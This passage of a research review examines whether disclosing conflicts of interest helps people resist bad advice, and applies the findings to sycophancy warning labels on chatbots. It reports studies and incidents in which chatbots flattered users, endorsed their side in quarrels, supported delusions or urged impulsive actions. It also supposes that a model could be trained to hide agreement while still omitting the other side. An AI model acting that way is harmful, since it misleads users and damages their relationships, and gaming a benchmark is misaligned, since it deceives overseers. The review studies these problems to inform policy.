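| 5. Advisee chooses in private | 15% | 59% | |
| 5. Advisee chooses in front of the advisor | 28% | 88% | |
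| 5. The same advisees, after a chance to change in private | 28% | 50% | |
| 6. Advisor has extra knowledge | 64% | 87% | |

*Share of advisees who took the worse die after the advisor recommended it.*

In the third experiment, some advisees learned of the advisor's conflict of interest from a note on the back of their instructions, which asked them not to mention it to him. They trusted the advice about as little as advisees whose advisor told them himself, but far fewer followed it. The fourth experiment added a note telling advisees that the advisor knew they had been informed. Compliance was lowest when he didn't know, since he then could not interpret their rejecting his advice as a refusal to help him.

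A warning from an outside source removed the backfire, but it seems to have left advisees about as likely to follow bad advice as they would have been with no warning. Neither experiment included a group without disclosure, so the nearest comparison is the first experiment, where 53% of advisees who didn't know about the conflict followed bad advice. In the third, 52% followed it after reading the note, although die B was slightly less attractive than before.

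The fifth experiment tested the effect of privacy. The advisor's reward was now a $5 voucher, emailed days later, so he could leave before the advisee chose. Privacy lowered compliance whether or not he disclosed, but disclosure still raised it from 15% to 59%. Evidently, much of the pressure didn't depend on him watching. If she chose die A, he would still lose the voucher and eventually find out.

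Other advisees in that experiment chose in front of the advisor and could change their minds after he left. With disclosure, 88% first took the worse die, and 43% of those then switched, leaving 50%. Nobody who had followed the advice without disclosure switched. Loewenstein and colleagues call this a "cooling-off" period before choosing, but the full report describes a second chance to choose, without any long wait. The result therefore supports letting people reverse a decision in private more directly than making them wait. The final gap between 50% with disclosure and 28% without it was not significant, but with only 49 advisees, a real difference of that size could easily have gone undetected.

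### Fear of insulting the advisor

People may also follow advice they distrust because refusing would imply that the adviser is biased, a worry called insinuation anxiety. A patient could decline to join a drug trial for many reasons, such as being satisfied with her present drug. But if her doctor has just mentioned that he earns a fee for enrolling patients, her refusal could also suggest that she thinks he can be bought. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) distinguishes this worry from the wish to help. A customer can turn down a used-car dealer without insulting him because both know he wants to sell the car, but turning down a friend who offers the same car is harder because it suggests that the friend puts profit first. The die-roll advice was so plainly self-serving that rejecting it would insinuate little, so the researchers attribute those results to the pressure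 to help.

In three experiments testing for insinuation anxiety, participants imagined being a patient and listened to a recorded doctor. The largest had 785 participants. The doctor recommended either a colonoscopy earlier than the guidelines advised or surgery at a distant centre, and he stood to earn more if the patient agreed. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | No disclosure | Doctor discloses | Doctor discloses because the law requires it | Clinic discloses in writing |
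|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the doctor | 3.91 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.32 |
| Worry that refusing would signal distrust | 2.28 | 2.73 | 2.78 | 2.54 |
| Likelihood of following the advice | 3.73 | 3.14 | 3.25 | 2.89 |

Every form of disclosure increased the worry but also made participants less likely to follow the advice. The clinic's written notice reduced compliance most (*d* = −0.78, compared with −0.52 when the doctor disclosed the conflict). Participants also felt less inclined to help the doctor after a disclosure, the reverse of the die-roll result.

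In one of the other two scenarios, 112 people heard a doctor recommend a drug trial. Disclosing the doctor's referral fee lowered trust and raised insinuation anxiety but did not detectably change compliance. In the other, 485 university alumni heard a doctor who needed patients for his own research, and disclosing this conflict made them less likely to follow his advice. It didn't matter whether he said that enrolling would be "helpful" or "tremendously helpful" to his career. This could mean patients notice a conflict without registering its size, but the test was weak because a separate group of participants had rated the two conflicts as nearly equal.

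Compliance rose only in a fourth experiment, with real money and a live advisor. On a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, a man offered 253 passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. They could take the $5 in cash or enter a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average of $4.72. He earned 50 cents whenever someone chose the lottery. Only 8% chose it when he gave no advice, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he mentioned that he would get a small bonus before recommending it, 42% chose it. When he instead mentioned that the lottery carried some risk, 17% chose it, so the extra conversation can't explain the increase.

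The evidence that insinuation anxiety caused the increase in compliance is weaker than the evidence for the increase itself. Passengers who heard about the bonus reported only slightly more of this anxiety, and the difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). The whole increase came from women. Among them, 47% chose the lottery after the disclosure, compared with 15% after the recommendation alone. Among men, 29% chose it after the disclosure and 32% after the recommendation alone. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference, and they couldn't explain it because the study had only one advisor, a man. Following the advice also cost a passenger only 28 cents on average, so avoiding an awkward moment took little money.

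The researchers think the participants who imagined being patients underestimated how uncomfortable it would be to refuse a real doctor. This is plausible because people who aren't feeling anxious tend to underestimate how anxiety would affect their behavior. But disclosure may also work roughly as intended when people don't have to face their adviser. The ferry experiment differed from the scenarios in too many ways for us to tell which explanation is right. If it's the second, warnings on chatbots are much more likely to work.

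### Surgeons who admitted a leaning towards surgery

All these advisors stood to gain something, but many surgeons recommend surgery because they believe in it. University of Utah Health's *When Doctors Admit Bias, Patients Are More Likely to Trust Them* (2016) reports a survey in which 79% of male surgeons would have chosen surgery for their own early prostate cancer, while 92% of radiation oncologists would have chosen radiation. Some surgeons tell patients about this leaning. Their disclosure is the closest human parallel to a sycophancy label, because both describe a disposition acquired in training rather than a payment for a particular answer.

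Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, first examined recorded consultations between surgeons and 219 men with prostate cancer at four Veterans Affairs hospitals. In 35 of the consultations, the surgeon acknowledged a bias towards surgery. Of those 35 patients, 25 (71%) chose surgery, compared with 47 (about a quarter) of the other 184. The two groups had not differed significantly beforehand in how much they wanted surgery, and the difference in treatment remained after the researchers controlled for factors such as demographics and cancer stage.

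Even so, the recordings can't show that disclosure persuaded anyone. Surgeons who disclosed their bias also recommended surgery more strongly, which might account for the difference by itself. The stronger recommendations could be a sign of moral licensing, or perhaps surgeons were more likely to mention their specialty when they already thought surgery suited the patient.

The researchers therefore ran a randomised experiment with 447 men who did not have prostate cancer. Each watched an actor playing a surgeon describe surgery and radiation, and about half also heard a disclosure. Of those who heard it, 74% chose surgery, compared with 64% of the others. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 1 to 18 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be very small. The men had understood the message, since 66% of those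 who heard it thought the surgeon was likely to be biased, compared with 40% of those who didn't.

Unlike the die-roll advisees, these men trusted their advisor more after the disclosure. Average trust was 5.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.44 without it, according to a press report, *Disclosure of Specialty Bias Shown to Impact Treatment Outcomes* (2016). The effect is small (*d* of about 0.2). The men who heard the disclosure were no more likely to want to see a radiation oncologist before deciding, although a second opinion is the obvious response to learning that a surgeon favours surgery.

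The wording of the disclosure may explain much of this. According to the press report, the actor said, "Remember, I am a surgeon, so I know more about surgery than radiation." This tells listeners that he is an expert on surgery, and they have to infer any bias themselves, as many did. The researchers based the wording on remarks in the hospital recordings, so it was realistic. But the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the surgeon had said that he tends to recommend surgery even when radiation would be just as good.

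The physician study also can't show that disclosure left anyone worse off. The researchers regarded the treatments as about equally effective, so choosing surgery wasn't a mistake in the way that rolling the worse die was. Disclosure increased the bias's influence on patients' choices when it was meant to reduce it, but this isn't clearly a backfire in the sense used here.

### When a disclosed tie sounds like expertise

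A financial tie can also make an advisor look competent. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, ran one field study and five experiments with online blogs, where a short, clear and conspicuous disclosure competed for attention with the rest of the post. Readers who saw a disclosure trusted the blogger more than readers who didn't, and thought better of the recommendation and even the sponsor. They apparently assumed that a company wouldn't pay a blogger who didn't know the subject. The effect depended on quick, automatic reading, and readers who stop to think about what the disclosure means are less likely to draw that conclusion.

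Loewenstein and colleagues say that a doctor's disclosure can raise trust, because patients may take it as a sign of honesty or take payments from a drug company as a sign of professional standing. They also cite a survey in which more than 90% of patients in cancer research trials had little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. A warning about such ties can do little to protect patients who don't see them as a problem.

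Rose and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, ran a randomised field experiment in which doctors' industry ties were disclosed to their actual patients. According to Deck and Tracy's summary, disclosure made patients more aware of these ties but did not affect whether they attended their appointments or how much trust and confidence in doctors they reported. In the earlier studies, by contrast, disclosure lowered trust in the imaginary doctors and raised trust in the surgeon on video.

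One possible reason is that patients make an exception for their own doctor. Sah and colleagues cite earlier research in which many patients accepted that conflicts might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor. However, attendance in the trial doesn't show how patients treat their doctor's advice, because a patient can keep an appointment and then question every prescription.

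### Which of these effects could occur with a chatbot

Every advisor in these experiments was human, whether in person, on a recording or behind a blog, so the results don't show whether users feel awkward contradicting a chatbot. Insinuation anxiety can affect only users who do. It seems most likely with companion chatbots, because closeness appears to matter. *Insinuation Anxiety* cites a study in which dental patients chose more expensive treatment the longer they had known their dentist.

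But even a user who would hate to offend a chatbot has little reason to worry about offending a sycophantic one. When a chatbot tells a woman that she was right in a quarrel with her sister, she is under no social pressure to accept the answer, because she already agrees with it. Users are more likely to feel that pressure when a chatbot pushes for something they don't want, such as when a shop's chatbot recommends a more expensive phone.

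Who makes the disclosure may also matter. In the die-roll experiments, people complied less when the disclosure came in a note from the experimenters than when the advisor made it. A banner that a company places above the chat is more like the experimenters' note, while a shopping chatbot that mentions its commission mid-conversation is more like the advisor disclosing its own interest. If people respond to chatbots at all as they do to human advisors, the banner should be safer.

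The pressure to help can arise whenever someone gains from the advice, even if the advisor has no feelings. In the die-roll experiment, disclosure still raised compliance with bad advice when advisees chose in private, after the advisor had gone. A user who knows that commissions pay for a free chatbot might follow a sponsored recommendation as a small favour to the company, much as some of Deck and Tracy's advisees seem to have wanted their advisor to earn his bonus. A user who is told that a chatbot is sycophantic has no such favour to do, because nobody earns a commission when she decides that she was right.

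Admitting a bias can make an advisor seem honest or competent even without this social pressure, so this effect could carry over to chatbots most easily. A user who reads a label saying that a chatbot may agree with her too readily could conclude that the company is being frank, and that she can rely on the answers it still lets the chatbot give. The label would then increase her trust in the answers it was meant to make her doubt.

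The human studies suggest that whether a disclosure raises or lowers trust depends on its wording. Trust rose when a surgeon's disclosure on video drew attention to his knowledge, and when a blogger's sponsorship could pass for a credential. It fell when a doctor disclosed a referral fee. The sycophancy label that Ibrahim and colleagues tested ("even when you are wrong") describes a fault without suggesting a credential, so on this evidence it should lower trust. A notice that a chatbot "is designed to be supportive and to understand your point of view" would describe much the same tendency, but it would sound more like the surgeon's disclosure and so might raise trust.

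## Disclosure when the conflict can be avoided

The coin-jar and die-roll advisors could not avoid their conflict of interest because the experimenters fixed how they earned money. Disclosure could therefore only change what they told the advisees. Many real advisors have more choice. A doctor can turn down a drug company's dinners, and a broker can charge clients a fee instead of taking commissions. If the rules require such an advisor to disclose a conflict, he can avoid the embarrassment by getting rid of the conflict.

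### Three experiments with a grid of dots

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether advisors do this. In each of their three experiments, the advisor learned exactly how many dots were filled in on a grid of 900. The advisee saw only nine of the 900 positions but knew that the advisor had the right number. She earned $5 if her estimate was within 10 dots of it. The two never met.

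In the first experiment, with 97 pairs of Pittsburgh residents, the advisors couldn't avoid the conflict. An advisor earned $5 if the advisee's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The advice averaged 28.86 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 91.52 when the advisor had to disclose it (*d* of about 0.66). Advisees trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but on average they didn't discount it at all. Their estimates averaged 100 dots too high, compared with 14 when the conflict was hidden.

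In the second experiment, with 101 pairs, each advisor first chose how to be paid. Advisors could refuse the conflict of interest and earn $5 if the advisee guessed accurately, or accept it and earn $10 if the advisee guessed at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% of advisors accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they knew the advisee would learn their choice.

The third experiment repeated this choice with 248 university alumni as advisors and students as advisees, and added a condition in which disclosure was voluntary.

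| Experiment and condition | Advisors with a conflict | Average advice, dots above the truth | Advisees within 10 dots | Advisees' average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No choice, conflict hidden | 100% | 29 | 28% | $1.37 |
| 1. No choice, conflict disclosed | 100% | 92 | 13% | $0.65 |
| 2. Choice, no disclosure | 63% | 62 | 14% | $0.71 |
| 2. Choice, mandatory disclosure | 33% | 8 | 35% | $1.73 |
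| 3. Choice, no disclosure | 39% | 57 | 30% | $1.49 |
| 3. Choice, mandatory disclosure | 16% | 23 | 51% | $2.53 |
| 3. Choice, voluntary disclosure | 24% | 32 | 52% | $2.59 |

Disclosure more than doubled advisees' pay in the second experiment and raised it by about 70% in the third. Both differences were statistically significant. In the first experiment, disclosure roughly halved their pay, but that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

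### Why the effect reversed

An advisor who can avoid a conflict of interest can use disclosure to show that he has done so. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that he might want to do this to seem honest to himself and the advisee, or because he expects her to be more likely to follow his advice, which would earn him $5.

The advisors' own explanations suggest that they refused the conflict out of honesty. In the second experiment, 74% of those who refused gave a purely ethical reason. People like to describe their motives this way, but the earnings also support this explanation, since advisors who refused made $1.79 on average and those who accepted made $3.33. In the third experiment, however, disclosure also made the conflict less profitable. Without disclosure, advisors who accepted it earned $3.41 more than those who refused. They earned $1.36 more with mandatory disclosure and $1.15 less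 with voluntary disclosure, though neither of these differences was statistically significant.

Fewer conflicts explain only part of the advisees' gain. In the third experiment, without disclosure, 42% of advisees were accurate when their advisor had refused the conflict, compared with 10% when the advisor had accepted it. If mandatory disclosure had changed only the number of advisors who accepted, the overall share of accurate advisees would have risen from 30% to about 37%, but it rose to 51%. Most of the remaining gain came from advisees whose advisors had refused the conflict. These advisors' suggestions were within one dot of the truth on average, with or without disclosure, but disclosure let advisees recognise the good advice and use it, which raised the share who were accurate from 42% to 59%. In the second experiment, the same share rose only from 33% to 37%.

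Disclosure didn't detectably increase bias among the advisors who still chose a conflict, although it had done so when advisors had no choice. Their advice was 99 dots too high without disclosure and 52 with it in the second experiment, and 144 and 146 in the third. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing is weaker in people who chose their conflict, because they can't tell themselves that they were honest in a situation they couldn't avoid. But advisors who accept a conflict they must disclose probably differ from those who accept one they can keep secret, so random assignment doesn't make the two groups comparable. Also, only 17 and 14 advisors in the two experiments accepted a conflict under mandatory disclosure.

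None of the experiments randomly varied whether advisors could avoid the conflict of interest, so the claim that choice alone turns disclosure from harmful to beneficial rests on a comparison between experiments. The first experiment also differed from the others in its pay scheme, which rewarded even a slight overestimate. The benefit of disclosure when advisors can avoid the conflict is well supported, because the researchers assigned disclosure at random and found the benefit twice.

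### When disclosure is voluntary

Advisors behaved much the same when they could choose whether to disclose. Only 20 of 85 accepted the conflict. All 65 who refused it told the advisee so, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it disclosed it. Most of the 11 said the advisee had a right to know. Two said she would have guessed anyway, and two hoped disclosure would persuade her to cooperate. This is the same pressure to help that raised compliance in the die-roll experiments.

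Game theorists have long predicted something like this. If advisors who have no conflict can prove it, they will all do so. Advisees can then infer that any advisor who stays silent has a conflict, so advisors gain nothing by staying silent.

The argument depends on people noticing when an advisor doesn't disclose, and the experimenters made sure of that by telling advisees whenever an advisor had chosen not to. Outside the laboratory, people often don't notice. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films that studios don't show to critics before release earn more than films with bad reviews, because some of the audience don't infer that the studio had something to hide. A chatbot user is similarly unlikely to notice that a company has published nothing about how often its model flatters people, so voluntary disclosure would probably put less pressure on developers than it put on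 these advisors.

### Doctors who changed before anyone saw the data

Sah and Loewenstein conclude that disclosure works best when it changes the behaviour of the people who must disclose. Loewenstein and colleagues had already drawn the same lesson from research on health and safety warnings. For example, restaurants in Los Angeles improved their hygiene after they had to post their inspection grades, and carmakers improved their designs after rollover ratings were published.

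The closest field evidence on advisors comes from American laws that require drug companies' payments to doctors to be made public. Massachusetts adopted one in 2009. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) compared 48 months of prescriptions for 262 drugs by 5,730 doctors in Massachusetts and four other states. After the law, Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs relative to doctors in the other states. The decline began before the state had released any data, so patients and hospital managers can't have caused all of it by reacting to the figures. Chao and Larkin think some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid appearing biased.

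The size of the effect is much less certain. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, a summary of the same research, puts the decline at about 4%. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, also found that prescriptions fell, using insurance claims from counties on either side of the Massachusetts border. But an earlier version's estimates, reported in the University of Michigan's *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments*, are about ten times as large. Prescriptions of brand-name statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics fell by 40% to 59%, and prescriptions of their generic equivalents by 32% to 46%. Generic manufacturers generally don't pay doctors, so doctors had no conflict to hide when they prescribed generics. The researchers suggest that doctors who were watching their own behaviour may have begun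 to prescribe too little. Or something else may have changed in Massachusetts at the same time.

As well as making payments public, the Massachusetts law required companies to adopt a code of conduct, train their staff and undergo annual audits, with fines of up to $5,000 for each deliberate violation (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025, *From symbolism to substance*). Any estimate of the law's effect therefore combines the effects of these measures with that of disclosure.

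The national law, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, provides a cleaner test. Companies began recording payments for it in August 2013, and the government has published them since 2014. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, reversed the earlier comparison. They expected the national law to change less in Massachusetts and Vermont, which already had disclosure laws, than in New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island. Among 1,249 physicians in counties along the borders between the two groups of states, the national law reduced new prescriptions of brand-name statins by 7%, with little change in generics. The reduction was 15% among the third of physicians whose prescriptions had cost the most beforehand. As in Massachusetts, most of the decline came after companies had to start reporting payments but before the public could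 look up a doctor.

In 2021, the government extended the law to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 440,136 of these clinicians with physicians, whose reporting rules had not changed. The extension raised the generic share of their prescriptions by only 0.23 percentage points, which the researchers consider too little to matter clinically. These clinicians had less to give up, since those who received payments got about $500 a year on average, compared with $2,700 for physicians, and 85% of their prescriptions were already generic.

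Doctors seem to have responded to the prospect of publication, since few patients learned what the companies had published. In a national survey by Kanter and colleagues, cited in *Orthopaedic Trauma Surgeons' Financial Relationships With Industry*, the share of patients who knew that payment data were public rose only from 9.8% in 2014 to 12.9% in 2016. Just 3.1% knew whether their own doctor had received payments. Publication may still have harmed honest doctors. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, a study of 1,388 adults, linked it to lower trust in people's own doctors, whether or not those people knew of any payments.

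Disclosure may have the least effect on doctors with the largest conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein expect it to deter people more when the temptation is larger, because a paid holiday looks much worse than a free pen. But UCLA Anderson Review reports that the physicians who took the most from drug companies didn't significantly change their prescribing after the Massachusetts law. In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, Guo and colleagues found no significant average change in the payments themselves, and possible increases for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. Some people evidently keep a conflict that pays well enough, even when it is made public.

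### Insurance agents who avoided the disclosure instead

An advisor can also avoid a disclosure rule by switching to a conflict that the rule doesn't cover. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) observed this in India by sending trained people posing as customers to life insurance agents. Term insurance, which pays out only if the holder dies within a fixed period, was the best choice for most customers. The researchers calculated that term insurance plus a savings account could be worth more than six times as much as a whole life policy, which bundles insurance with savings. But whole life policies earned agents far more commission, and agents overwhelmingly recommended them.

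On 1 July 2010, the Indian regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commission on one type of whole life policy, whose savings go into shares. Agents already had to disclose the policy's total charges, so the only new information for customers was how much of those charges went to the agent.

Before the rule, agents recommended these share-linked policies in 80% to 90% of visits by customers who asked about them. Immediately afterwards, this fell to between 40% and 65%. The estimated drop was 25 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers allowed for differences between the visits. Agents instead recommended ordinary whole life policies, which also paid high commissions, but which agents did not have to disclose. They recommended term insurance no more often than before.

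The researchers compared visits before and after the rule, but the two sets differed. In particular, more of the later visits were to agents of the state-owned insurer. The mix of agents doesn't explain the change, though, because recommendations also fell by 30 points among agents of government-owned insurers alone. Among agents of private insurers, the drop was not significant.

The result fits the dot experiments. Agents avoided what they would have had to disclose, but the rule let them do so without helping the customer. Sah and Loewenstein's advisors had only two options, and the one that required no embarrassing disclosure was also the honest one.

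A different experiment in the same study found something close to sycophancy in people. The researchers randomly varied which product the customer needed and which one she said she had heard was good. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation if she needed cheap cover, and 10 points more likely if she said she had heard it was good. Agents went along with a customer's mistaken beliefs even when correcting her would have earned them more commission, presumably because contradicting a customer can lose the sale. A commission disclosure would not have alerted her to this, because the agent was agreeing with her despite the lower commission.

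Competition sometimes helped. When a customer needed term insurance but preferred whole life, agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation if a rival agent, rather than a friend, had given her that idea. But most of the agents who included it recommended it as an addition to a whole life policy.

### Who can avoid a chatbot's conflict

How these results apply to a chatbot depends on who counts as the advisor. A deployed model can't change how it was trained, just as the advisors in the first dot experiment couldn't decline their pay. But its developer can retrain it, change its instructions or withdraw it. If the developer would rather fix the model than publish an unflattering fact about it, a disclosure rule could protect even users who never read the disclosure.

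For that to happen, the disclosure has to change when the model improves. An advisor who refused the conflict in the dot experiments no longer had to disclose one. An identity label gives a developer no such incentive, because it stays the same however much the model improves. A banner stating that chatbots may agree with users too readily has the same weakness if every company must display it regardless of how its model behaves. The notification that the US attorneys general asked for, sent to users after harmful sycophantic answers, gives developers a better incentive, since a less sycophantic model would trigger fewer embarrassing messages. But a less sensitive detector would also reduce the number of messages, and the Indian agents show how readily people avoid disclosing a bias instead of removing it.

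Published sycophancy scores could work like restaurant grades, but only if testers agree on what to measure. The SycEval and ELEPHANT benchmarks put Google's Gemini at opposite ends of their rankings, so a company free to choose its test could pick one on which its model scores well. If a developer is judged only on how often its model openly agrees with users, it might also train the model to stop writing "you're right" while still leaving out the other side of a quarrel. That would be like moving insurance customers from share-linked policies to ordinary whole life.

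OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update shows that a developer can respond quickly when a problem is exposed. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports widespread complaints between those dates that the chatbot praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Within days, every user had an earlier version of the model, so the withdrawal helped even people who hadn't heard of the problem and wouldn't have read a warning label.

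The episode is weaker evidence for disclosure rules than it may seem. Users exposed the problem without any rule because the flattery was so blatant. If a model only slightly shifted its answers towards each user's opinion, users would have no striking screenshots to share. The withdrawal was also easy, since OpenAI had the earlier version ready and had offered the new one for only three days. It would be harder to remove a tendency that users like and that the company has spent months training into a model.

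OpenAI's proposed remedy also leaves some of the conflict in place. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, the company promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it trains on their feedback. That should discourage flattery that people later regret. But a woman who never finds out she was wrong about her sister may stay satisfied with the answer for years.

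### Would a warning make the model's own answers worse?

Developers' reactions don't show how a model would behave if its instructions mentioned the warning. Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to favour one brand of phone and adds that customers have seen a notice about this. A human advisor in that position has a conflict he can't avoid and knows that he has disclosed it. The coin-jar advisors exaggerated most in that situation.

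A model might do the same for different reasons. It has learned from human writing, in which people often push harder once they have admitted an interest. It might also treat the notice as permission, as if the customer had agreed to hear a sales pitch. But mentioning the warning in the instructions could equally make the answers more careful, because the words "biased" and "sycophantic" might steer the model away from the behaviour they describe. Some human advisors also toned down their advice when they expected the advisee to be suspicious.

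Disclosure may affect a sales chatbot and an ordinary assistant differently. The sales chatbot could exaggerate strategically, since stronger claims would serve its goal. A sycophantic assistant has no instruction to make the user believe anything in particular, and no obvious reason to agree with her more because she has been warned. The experiments on people can't show how either chatbot would respond, but a developer could find out fairly easily by giving a model the same questions with and without the notice in its instructions.

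## Sycophancy labels tested in live conversations

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how sycophantic answers harmed people who consulted a chatbot about a quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues then reused most of the method to test whether a sycophancy label reduces that harm.

### What sycophantic advice does to people in a quarrel

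Cheng and colleagues first checked how readily chatbots side with the user. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every dispute, the forum's members had blamed the poster. Eleven leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, still endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat. One version of the chatbot endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved of it. Cheng and colleagues explain in their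 preprint (2025) that the disputes were ambiguous and fairly minor, partly so that the chat could change people's minds and partly to spare them distress.

Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing their behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
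|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, replies in a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, replies said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

*Average rating after sycophantic answers minus average rating after disapproving ones.*

The effects were smallest, though still clearly significant, for real disputes, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

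These figures compare approval with disapproval, so they overstate what sycophancy does by itself. In the live chat, participants rated themselves about 5.2 after the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after the disapproving one. Someone who would have answered 4.7 without any chatbot would have moved up or down by half a point. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took "neutral" answers as approval. An ordinary assistant would not have been a neutral comparison either, since in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant not told to be sycophantic agreed with users 71.7% to 79.9% of the time.

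*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Across 30 decision situations and 1,500 participants, AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the model flattered them and disproportionately offered considerations on their side. Most of the experts Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this benefit, but the information in the advice usually mattered more than the sycophancy.

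The two results are compatible. A chatbot can give someone a lot of new information about an investment, but its only information about her quarrel is what she has typed. Personal disputes are therefore probably among the cases where sycophancy does the most damage, and a label that worked there would be valuable. But it would be a mistake to assume that the average user of a sycophantic chatbot makes worse decisions than she would without it.

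### Four banners above the same chatbot

In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested an identity label by telling some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI. An AI had written all the replies. Participants who were told the advice came from an AI rated its quality 0.64 points lower and the advisor's integrity 1.09 points lower. Sycophantic replies still had about the same effect on both groups. An experiment of this size could have missed a difference of nearly half a point in that effect, so the result doesn't show that the label left it unchanged.

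Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings in a live chat. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept those who had experienced a dispute very similar to one of four descriptions, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. The 2,610 people in the final analysis each discussed their own dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The researchers instructed the chatbot to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one, so it would not bring up an apology by itself.

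The four groups differed only in the banner shown above the chat throughout. One group saw no banner, one saw the identity label, one saw the shorter sycophancy label, and one saw the longer sycophancy label, which also warned of "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

The identity label had no detectable effect on what people thought of the chatbot. Both sycophancy labels lowered their opinion of it somewhat. The shorter one reduced moral trust, which is belief in the chatbot's integrity (*d* = −0.18), and performance trust, which is belief in its competence (−0.11). It also reduced how objective the chatbot seemed (−0.11) and how likely people were to use it again (−0.15). The longer label had similar effects on these measures (−0.16, −0.11, −0.11 and −0.11, in the same order), and also made the answers seem lower in quality (−0.14). Describing the harm therefore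 added little to the effect of the shorter warning. Neither sycophancy label detectably changed how much people felt understood, validated and cared about by the chatbot.

These changes are small. A *d* of −0.11 means that about 54% of people who saw the label rated the chatbot less objective than the average person without a label did. The evidence for the longer label may also be a little weaker than reported. The two labels had the same effect on performance trust, in groups of about the same size, but the reported *p*-value is 0.049 for the shorter label and 0.011 for the longer one. With roughly 650 people per group, 0.049 is about right and 0.011 is too small.

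None of the banners had a statistically significant effect on feeling in the right or on willingness to repair the relationship.

| Banner | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) |
| Shorter sycophancy label | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) |
| Longer sycophancy label | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

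*Effect size* d *compared with no banner, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. A helpful label would lower the first rating and raise the second.*

### How much benefit the results leave open

Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if the confidence interval excluded any benefit of *d* = 0.15 or more. Only two of the six results meet this standard. Both are for willingness to repair, where the benefit could be as large as 0.14 with the identity label and 0.09 with the longer sycophancy label. The shorter sycophancy label misses the standard on that outcome, with a possible benefit of up to 0.17. No label meets it for feeling in the right, where the benefit could be as large as 0.15 with the identity label, 0.19 with the shorter sycophancy label and 0.20 with the longer one.

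The researchers accurately write that the labels did not "reliably" reduce sycophancy's influence, but their own rule does not support their stronger claim that no label meaningfully changed either outcome. The rule was also hard to satisfy with this many people. Even a label with no effect would have failed it almost a quarter of the time because of chance differences between groups.

The two sycophancy labels are so alike that it is reasonable to treat them as one warning, although the researchers didn't plan to. Together they lower people's feeling of being in the right by about 0.085 (interval roughly −0.18 to +0.01), which is weak evidence of a small benefit. They raise willingness to repair by about 0.025 (interval −0.07 to +0.12), which would pass the rule. So the labels may have made people slightly less sure that they were right, but probably did little to make them want to apologise.

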